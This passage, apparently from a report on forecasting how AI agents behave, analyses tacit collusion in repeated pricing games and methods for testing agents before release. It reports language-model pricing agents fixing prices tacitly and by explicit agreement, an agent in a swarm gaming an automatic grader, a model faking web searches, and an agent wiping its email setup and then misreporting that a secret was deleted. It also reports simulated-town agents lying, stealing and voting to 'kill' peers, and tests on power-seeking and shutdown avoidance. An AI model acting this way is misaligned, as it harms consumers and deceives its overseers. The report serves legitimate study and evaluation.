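A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost Π today and nothing afterwards. Holding is at least as good when Π ÷ (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. It rises with the number of sellers because each one has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cutting its price. The threat of a permanent price war is believable because no seller can do better by charging more once the others are pricing at cost.

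Interest rates hardly matter from one day to the next, so δ mostly reflects how likely the market is to continue and how far ahead the agent looks. If the market has a 10% chance of closing after each day, δ is 0.9, which is just enough for ten sellers. An agent told to maximise today's profit has a δ of zero. If everybody knows which day is the last, the threat is empty on that day, so all the sellers cut their prices. The threat is then empty on the day before too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

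For markets where a seller doesn't win or lose everything at once, the general condition is

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

where C is a seller's profit per period while everyone holds the price, D is its profit in the period when it cuts, and N is its profit per period in the price war.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested whether language-model agents respond to patience as this kind of theory predicts. It set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. Prices ended up about 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, about 10% above with one patient and one impatient agent, and roughly at that level with two impatient agents. When one of two patient agents had less access to its rival's past prices, and so was worse at noticing price cuts, prices were 7% above the competitive level.

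The number of sellers had a less regular effect. Prices were 36% above the competitive price with three patient agents, 11% above with four, and 3% above with five. Part of the increase from two sellers to three may arise because the markup is measured against the competitive price, which falls as sellers join.

### Too many equilibria

Π cancels out of the first condition, so the threshold is the same for every high price. If δ is 0.9, the three sellers can sustain a price of $2.15, $1.83 or $1.60. They can also divide the sales unequally, as long as each gets at least a tenth of the total profit, because a seller with a smaller share would gain by cutting its price. Shorter price wars can also sustain high prices if they cost the sellers enough. Competing every day remains an equilibrium however patient the sellers are, since no seller gains by raising its price alone.

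Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Bichler and colleagues describe repeated-game theory as an "existence theory, not a selection theory", meaning it shows which outcomes the agents could sustain but not which one they will reach. The operator's three named courses of action can all be equilibria of the same market, so the theory gives no basis for assigning a probability of 0.45 to one and 0.27 to another.

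The theory still helps rule out some outcomes. If the agents are too impatient, this sort of price agreement shouldn't last, and the operator can assign it a lower probability. The condition also shows which rule changes would matter, such as making price cuts harder for rivals to see.

### Estimating the game by simulation

The operator usually can't write down the payoffs of a real market, but empirical game-theoretic analysis can estimate them by running agents against each other. The analyst chooses a few candidate strategies, simulates combinations of them, records the average earnings in a payoff table and finds the table's equilibria. The analyst then looks for new strategies that would do better against those equilibria, adds them and repeats the process. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) recommends starting with the most salient strategies and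 adding others based on the results. A strategy can be a hand-written rule or a complete language-model agent with its scaffold. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses "styles of play" as strategies, which analysts can find by looking for distinct behaviours in recorded games.

Suppose two sellers each choose between a high price of $2.10 and a low price of $1.90 every day. They pay $1.50 a bottle, and shoppers buy 300 bottles from whoever is cheaper. The market has a 10% chance of closing after each day, so it lasts ten days on average. "Match" is tit for tat, starting at the high price. With enough simulations, a seller's average earnings would be:

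| | Rival always holds | Rival always cuts | Rival matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | $900 | $0 | $900 |
| Always cut | $1,200 | $600 | $660 |
| Match | $900 | $540 | $900 |

If the analyst starts with only "always hold" and "always cut", the one equilibrium is for both sellers to cut, because cutting earns more whatever the rival does. The analyst then looks for a better response to a rival that always cuts. Matching earns $540 against that rival, while cutting earns $600, so an analyst who adds only best responses would stop here and forecast competition. But if matching is on the list from the start, the table has a second equilibrium in which both sellers match and earn $900. The analyst therefore still needs a good initial list, such as the one the operator made from its templates, because searching for best responses can miss strategies like matching.

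Adding strategies can also remove an equilibrium. If the market lasts exactly ten days and both agents know it, every figure in the table stays the same, but the best response to matching is now to match for nine days and cut on the tenth, which earns $930. Once the analyst adds that strategy, the best response to it is to start cutting on the ninth day, and so on until both agents always cut.

The table's accuracy depends on the number of simulations behind it. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives an example in which three bidders in a series of auctions each use one of three versions of a bidding rule, and every distinct combination is simulated 10,000 times. That many simulations may be necessary even in the small market above, because its random length makes earnings vary so much. With 100 runs per combination, the $60 difference between cutting and matching against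 a rival that cuts has a standard error of about $80, so the table could easily show the wrong equilibrium. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to $8.

Three sellers with three strategies form only ten distinct combinations, but eight sellers with ten strategies form 24,310. Simulating each combination thousands of times would be prohibitively expensive with language-model agents, which cost money on every move. Even with ordinary programs, the analysis in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) took tens of years of processor time, spread over about six months. The paper also acknowledges that the strategies in such a game are a severely restricted subset of those available. An equilibrium of the table is therefore a forecast only for agents that choose from the analyst's list.

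### Strategies that spread or disappear

Retailers may replace a pricing agent that earns little with one that earns more, so the mix of strategies in the marketplace can change even if no individual agent learns anything. The replicator equation describes this:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of agents using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current mix, and f̄ is the average payoff across all agents. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, and those with below-average payoffs become less common.

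The equation can show which of several equilibria a population will approach from a given starting mix of strategies. Suppose that 30% of sellers match, 70% always cut, and sellers meet in random pairs. From the table, matching earns 0.3 × $900 + 0.7 × $540 = $648, while cutting earns 0.3 × $660 + 0.7 × $600 = $618, so matching spreads and eventually takes over. The two strategies earn the same when 20% of sellers match, and below that share cutting takes over instead. Equilibrium analysis alone allows either outcome, but an operator who can estimate the current mix can use the 20% threshold to choose which one to forecast.

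A population may also drift away from an equilibrium. Once every seller matches, "always hold" earns as much as matching, so it can become more common by chance. If more than about 44% of sellers always hold, cutting becomes more profitable than matching and starts to spread again.

In some games, the mix of strategies can cycle indefinitely. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applies the equation to strategies that people used in a game of dividing 100 troops among five battlefields. An even split of 20 troops per battlefield loses on three battlefields to 1, 32, 33, 1, 33. That division loses to 10, 10, 35, 35, 10, which loses to the even split. Each strategy spreads while the one it beats is common, so a forecast of the mix has to specify the date it applies to.

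The replicator equation never introduces a strategy that nobody is using, so a forecaster has to allow for new ones separately. It also assumes that retailers copy successful strategies, which they can do only if they can see which ones succeed. Adoption matters too, because a strategy can become less profitable as more retailers use it. Bichler and colleagues' agent, which sets a distribution over prices every 25 periods, took 71% to 72% of the combined profit against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. When two of these agents met, their prices fell so far that shoppers kept 95% of the available surplus.

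### What learning algorithms did

Early experiments on algorithmic pricing used Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that these programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one seller cut its price, the programs punished it temporarily and then gradually returned to high prices. This punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the derivation but serves the same purpose. The result also held when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.

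Economists disagree about how much this shows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who argue that prices can look collusive merely because the programs haven't explored enough alternatives. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, particularly on whether it learns from what it would have earned at other prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes practical barriers to using Q-learning agents, which often need long training and may be easy for competitors to exploit. But Lee also reports some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

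Results from other learning programs mostly support the competitive forecast. Bichler and colleagues ran seven of them in every pairing, in a market where the seller with the lowest price makes every sale. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings. In one of the exceptions, two copies of UCB, a program that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain, kept prices close to the maximum.

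Pairs of pricing programs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour. Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods, or about 14 months at the same rate. For a 30-day forecast, what the programs do while learning therefore matters far more than where they would eventually settle.

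### What language models did

Language models don't need a long training period in the market itself. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into the type of market Calvano and colleagues used and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without communicating or being instructed to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording greatly affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about price wars.

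GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models behave similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war would burn everyone's margin, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

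This suggests that an operator may not be able to prevent high prices by switching off messages. But Anthropic doesn't report the price level without the channel or the number of runs. The competitive equilibrium also predicts identical prices just above the wholesale price, so the evidence for collusion in the version without messages rests on Anthropic's description of it.

Lee's experiment is more detailed and includes sellers built on different models. Lee put four sellers in a market where shoppers have some loyalty to each product, so a slightly higher price doesn't lose every sale. Each unit cost 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. The sellers were agents using cheap models from four developers, with reasoning set to the minimum. They couldn't communicate and didn't know when the game would end. Lee ran each combination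 of models 20 times for 200 periods and measured profits over the last 50 periods. On the collusion index, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel.

| Models running the four sellers | Average collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
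| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

By the general condition given earlier, agents in this market can sustain the cartel price if their discount factor is at least about 0.56. Every agent was told to maximise long-run profit, so in theory all four models could have sustained that price. The results for Claude and DeepSeek are equally consistent with the theory, so a forecaster would have needed to know which model was setting the prices.

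GPT's negative score reflects overpricing, not fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, its sellers drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many shoppers bought nothing. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in the next period, and even a permanent price war would have more than doubled everyone's profit. The outcome was therefore not a stable cooperative equilibrium in any useful sense, although the agents called it one.

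Threats didn't clearly sustain the high prices that did make sense, either. After period 30, Gemini agents cut their price after only 22% of new undercuts by a rival, and Claude agents after 18%. The agents may have held their prices because they expected a punishment that would rarely have come. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium if each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. Such an equilibrium is fragile, because an agent that experiments will discover the mistake. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek agents priced a little below the others and took the largest share of the profit, while Gemini agents, which tended to lead prices upward, earned less than either DeepSeek or Claude agents.

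Bichler and colleagues also avoid calling their high-price patterns equilibria. Showing that a pattern is an equilibrium would require replacing one agent's policy with others, letting the remaining agents respond as they normally do, and finding that no replacement earns much more, which few pricing studies have done.

Researchers also disagree about whether a mixture of agents keeps prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences in patience, data and type of algorithm all weakened collusion. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely weakened it, and prices were still 21% above the competitive level. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and uniform markets (average indices of 0.31 and 0.40). The market with one seller of each model scored lower than the average of the four uniform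 markets, but the difference is no longer significant after correcting for seven such comparisons. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired models from different developers in a game where sellers choose quantities and found that mixing didn't reliably disrupt collusion.

Information seems to matter more than variety itself. In a two-seller market with some customer loyalty, Bichler and colleagues found that hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw price history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price had no such effect. But hiding the rival's price does not reliably prevent high prices. In a single run that paired two different scaffolds, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and took 71% of the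 profit in the final 100 periods.

### A game with one equilibrium

The difficulty in the pricing games could be that they have too many equilibria. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language-model agents in a game that has only one equilibrium, apart from rounding.

Fifty GPT-5 agents each decided whether to take part in something whose value grows with the number of participants, as a messaging app's does. Each agent had a different private value θ, from 0 to 49. Its payoff from taking part was

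θ + βN − p

where N is the number of participants, p is the price, and β is the strength of the network effect, either 0.25 or 0.75. Before deciding, each agent stated how many participants it expected.

The benchmark was the fulfilled-expectation equilibrium, in which everyone expects the same number and that number turns out to be right. If k agents take part, they are the k with the highest values, and the least keen of them has a value of 50 − k. Setting that agent's payoff to zero gives

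k = (50 − p) ÷ (1 − β)

At a price of $42.50, the benchmark is therefore 10 participants with the weak network effect and 30 with the strong one. It assumes that all agents have the same model of the game and the same information, and that they solve the same equation.

The GPT-5 agents did not behave this way. With no history to look at, they expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices, and they disagreed with one another. Liu and colleagues measured the typical gap between an agent's expectation and the benchmark with the root mean squared error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. The units are participants, out of 50:

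| What the agents could see | Weak network effect | Strong network effect |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Steadily rising or falling prices, shortest history | 6.2 to 9.0 | 11.1 to 17.2 |
| Steadily rising or falling prices, longest history | 2.2 to 2.5 | 5.0 to 5.2 |
| Zigzagging prices, shortest history | 15.9 to 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Zigzagging prices, longest history | 4.3 to 6.5 | 9.1 to 13.9 |

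The benchmark ranged from 0 to 50 participants in steps of ten. An agent that always answered 25 would have had an error of 17.1. With zigzagging prices and a short history, the agents' errors were about that large or larger. The errors may be larger with the strong network effect partly because the benchmark is more sensitive to price there. A one-dollar change moves it by four participants, compared with 1.3 under the weak effect.

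History made a great deal of difference to these agents, and so did the order of the prices, although in the standard theory what happened at yesterday's price is irrelevant once the agents know today's. A long record of steady changes brought their expectations fairly close to the equilibrium. A forecaster predicting a similar group would do better to start from the equilibrium and move the forecast towards the middle, with a larger adjustment if the agents have little history or a confusing one.

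The errors are in the agents' expectations, which are not quite the same as their actions. An agent with a value of 45 should take part at a price of $42.50 whether it expects ten participants or thirty. The actual number of participants could therefore be closer to the equilibrium than the table suggests.

An equilibrium forecast can also be accurate when the problem is simple enough. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the agents came within 5% of the competitive price in a single-period game.

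### Steering another agent's learning

An agent can sometimes change what another agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. An ordinary learner treats its rival as fixed and looks for the best response, while a shaper anticipates that the rival will update its policy after they interact and chooses actions that push the update in a useful direction. For example, a seller might reward a rival's agent for high prices until the agent learns to keep them high, and then undercut it.

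The first well-known opponent-shaping method, LOLA, includes the opponent's next learning step in the agent's update. Two LOLA agents can learn to play tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up defecting. But LOLA requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, and it covers only one update. A later method, M-FOS, treats a series of games in which the opponent keeps learning as one long game, and trains the agent to maximise its total reward across the series.

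Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this idea to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, played games of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every game. The shaper updated only after a series of five, so its training rewarded it for whatever its early moves had done to the opponent by the end. In each round, it saw the most recent moves and a running count of how often each combination had occurred. These are the average rewards per round after training:

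| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium forecast for a single round is mutual defection and a reward of 1 each. Instead, the opponent learned to keep cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected, even though it could have earned at least 1 by defecting too. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

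Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, while a shaper led its opponent to the stag equilibrium every time. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation, and its opponent's average reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86.

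The shaper's extra information alone doesn't explain its success, because giving an ordinary learner a summary of the game so far was not enough to produce the effect. The results also held when opponents started out more cooperative or less cooperative. But the experiments used one small model, games with two possible moves, and opponents that naively learned from every game. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test whether larger models are easier or harder to shape, or what happens when the agents can talk to each other.

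For the marketplace operator, the risk depends on which agents keep learning. If a vendor retrains its pricing agent every week on recent sales, a rival may be able to influence what it learns. An agent with fixed weights can't be shaped this way, although it can still adapt through its notes and price history. A rival can also lead a program that follows a simple rule. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent faced a program that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. From period 3, the agent posted the same price as the program. Each tie counted as a sale, so both prices climbed until they reached the maximum in period 21. The program's rule never changed, so a forecaster who knew it could have predicted the whole climb once the agent began to match.

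## Running the agents before deployment

All four models in Lee's pricing experiment could in theory have kept prices high, and only running them showed which ones did. Before release, a developer can run a thousand copies of an agent, each in a separate but identical market, and count how often each course of action occurs. These runs start from the beginning, whereas resampling starts from a saved decision point. They also don't require the forecaster to assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, as a simulated payoff table does.

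### From runs to a forecast

Suppose the marketplace operator requires vendors to submit their pricing agents for testing. It first specifies each agent's model version, prompts, tools and memory, and the market's costs, demand, rules and length. It will sort the runs into competition, silent matching and explicit agreement, using its existing definitions.

The operator then varies the conditions that are likely to differ after release. Five wordings of the owner's instructions, four sets of rivals and three ways of rewarding the agent make 60 combinations, and 50 runs of each come to 3,000 runs. The plain average over these runs is usually the wrong forecast, because some combinations are much more common in real markets than others. The forecast rate is

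r = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the rate in condition i and wᵢ is that condition's share of real markets. Suppose the agents agree on prices in 40% of runs when every rival can send messages, and in 2% of the other runs. If the two kinds of run are equally common in the test, the plain average is 21%. If only 10% of real markets are of the first kind, the forecast should be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

Each run needs a fresh copy of every agent and of the market. The operator should also use the number of runs as the sample size, rather than the number of agents, because agents in the same run influence one another. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a DeepMind experiment in which a swarm of agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and one of them found a way to cheat the automatic grader. The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, who used the trick, and 5% as converts, who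 hesitated and then used it. Another 24% were whistleblowers, who refused and took actions such as reporting the others. These percentages come from a single run. If no agent had found the trick, there would have been no exploiters, converts or whistleblowers, so the 9% is a poor forecast for the next swarm.

Classifying thousands of runs by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model, which makes mistakes. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran groups of ten agents in simulated towns, had a model flag possible lies in what the agents said and wrote, and checked the flags against the towns' records. In one town, the records confirmed only 12 of 28 flags. Seven were wrong because the model had treated true reports of theft and arson as fabrications and had confused vote-buying with deception. The records were too limited to judge the other nine. Agents in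 another town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all the towns. An operator that counted every price proposal as an agreement could similarly overcount agreements.

Classification errors matter most when the event is rare. If agents agree on prices in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the operator will get about 50 false alarms along with the ten real cases. The operator would have to read the flagged runs before using the count.

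The last calculation before release is an interval around each rate. If 12 of 200 runs end in explicit agreement, the estimate is 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a different number. A standard formula for proportions, the Wilson interval, gives the range as

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed proportion, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. The operator's investigation breaks even at 10%, so it might pay for a few hundred more runs before deciding. The interval allows only for chance variation between runs. It says nothing about how far the test market differs from the real one, so the operator also has to compare the forecast with what happens after release.

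### When nothing happens in 1,000 runs

An event that never occurs in testing can still have a rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no occurrences in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. If the developer then deploys the agent in 100,000 markets, a rate of 0.3% would produce about 300 occurrences. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the developer can't tell from the test. To lower the bound to one expected occurrence in 100,000 deployments, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

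The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the developer wrote 20 opening situations and ran each one 50 times. If the opening almost always determines the result, the 1,000 runs contain little more information than 20, and the bound for new openings rises to about 14%. More varied openings would help far more than extra runs of the same ones.

Targeting the runs at a suspect situation can also help. Suppose the developer suspects that agents form agreements mainly after a sudden fall in wholesale prices, which happens in 1% of markets. If 1,000 runs of that situation produce no agreements, the rate there should be below 0.3%. Agreements of this kind should then occur in at most 0.003% of all markets, or three in 100,000. The developer still needs separate evidence about the other 99% of markets, because its suspicion could be wrong and agreements could be forming there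 too.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Two situations that each produced no failures may carry very different risks. The agent might agree on prices once in a million attempts in one situation and once in fifty in the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference and uses it to predict failures that did not appear because the test was too small.

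A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sampling many answers to the query or, if it is looking for one exact wording, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the aim is to predict how high these probabilities will go in a larger set of queries.

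The first step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which makes the logarithm of S a straight line for high scores:

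log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n should exceed, they set S equal to 1/n, which gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

and the corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). (Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b in the formula for Q(n), but the plus sign follows from their previous line.)

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 market openings. One in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of ending in a price agreement, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The straight line implies that it falls by another third each time n increases tenfold. The developer would forecast that one opening in 10,000 has at least a 4.6% chance of ending in an agreement, and that one in 100,000 has at least about a 13% chance. The full method uses ten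 points instead of two.

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances, and made forecasts for large sets of requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. They compared the extreme-value method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into typical factors:

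| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | About 50 times too high or low | About 250 times |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 requests | 20 times | About 320 times |

Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a forecast that was off by a factor of 50 could have a small absolute error. The absolute errors in the first row averaged less than 0.02. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe agent.

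In another experiment, closer to the behaviour of agents, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as an assistant in various jobs. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The hardest cases were those where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5. In these cases, the extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

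Applying the method to a 30-day market would be expensive because it would take half a million rollouts, 500 for each of 1,000 openings. Only the highest scores affect the forecast, so a developer could stop early on openings that look safe. The method also assumes that agents will face the same kinds of situation in deployment as in the test. But a rival that finds an opening that works will reuse it, making it far more common than it was in the test. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3 and 3.5 models and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so a developer with a newer agent should first check whether its own highest scores follow a straight line.

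### Replaying real conversations

Real records can provide realistic test situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release, then ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

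When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past, covers only some of the categories of misbehaviour. On those categories, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simpler forecast did about as well overall. The replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so an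 operator can't use replays for those categories and the previous rates for the rest. An operator could reasonably give replays more weight after a vendor switches to a new model than after it corrects a typo in a prompt.

The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But repeating the old rates would probably also produce a high correlation, since some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others.

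The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. To find out why their forecasts went wrong, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

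Replaying a market is harder than replaying a chat because the rivals respond. Williams and colleagues generated only the next reply, and in early trials found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But chat users don't usually punish a model for its last answer. A seller's records show how rivals treated the old agent, and if the new agent undercuts more often, the rivals will start behaving differently after the first few price changes. The operator could start each test market from real records and then run live copies of all the agents.

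Outsiders usually lack such records. When Williams and colleagues applied the same method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A marketplace operator has an advantage over most outsiders because it already holds the listings and the messages sent through its system.

### Open-ended trials

The methods described so far estimate the rates of events that someone has defined in advance. In an open-ended trial, researchers give agents many tools and few fixed tasks, and record whatever happens. Such trials can reveal courses of action the forecaster hadn't listed, but they usually contain too few independent runs to estimate how often agents take them.

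Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents real email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own machines. (This is a different Shapira from the one who forecast the bargaining agents.) Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Another agreed to keep a stranger's secret and, because it had no tool for deleting the email containing the secret, wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, although the agent's owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

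Shapira, Wendler and colleagues wanted to show that such failures are possible, for which one case is enough, and did not try to estimate failure rates. The researchers could keep changing their approach until something worked, and people initiated most of what the agents did. The operator could base a test on the email case, in which an agent refuses a direct request and then grants the same request in another form, but would need its own runs to estimate how likely that failure is.

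The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, follows a group of agents for much longer. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes agents that share a goal, have memory files and their own virtual computers, and communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. The project began with four agents and has run for more than a year. Because the agents keep their memories, what they do one day depends on earlier days, so a year of activity counts as a single run. It can suggest how a group might change over time, but a second group could develop quite differently.

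Emergence AI, a company that helps small businesses build AI applications, ran the five towns that Akkil and colleagues describe. Each town ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could vote on laws, trade credits, steal and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. All ten agents survived in each of the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the Grok or GPT-5-mini towns. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, without saying how many, and found the same broad pattern. Their figures come from one run of each configuration, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

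The company released a second version in September 2026. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that this version had seven towns, lasted 16 days and included staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, another shock was a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world. The agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models, but a forecaster has only seven observations of how a town ends up, each from a different population. Neither account mentions repeated runs. If an event happens in a town's only run, its true rate in that town could be from 5% to 100% at 95% confidence.

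One result did recur in the second experiment. Actualno reports that the all-Grok town ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The Grok agents in the first experiment had also died out within four days. A forecast of this result based on the first experiment would have been right, and the two runs together are better evidence than either alone. But they are evidence only about Emergence's towns, where agents have to keep finding energy to stay alive.

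| Trial | Independent runs | What it can help predict | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of Chaos | One deployment of six agents | Which failures are possible with live tools | How often ordinary users would cause them |
| AI Village | One continuing group | How a group might change over a long period | Whether another group would change in the same way |
| First Emergence World | Several per population, with figures from one | Large differences between populations in the same town | Failure rates, or behaviour in other settings |
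| Emergence World 2 | Seven towns with different populations, no repeats mentioned | Possible reactions to staged shocks | How likely those reactions are |

### Partners, incentives and time

Repeating a test doesn't show how an agent will behave with partners the test left out. In the first Emergence World, Grok agents broke the rules against violence, theft and arson in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute such changes to the influence of the surrounding agents, but they report only one run of each town, so chance could also have played a part. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so agents with the same model can differ widely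 even in the same town.

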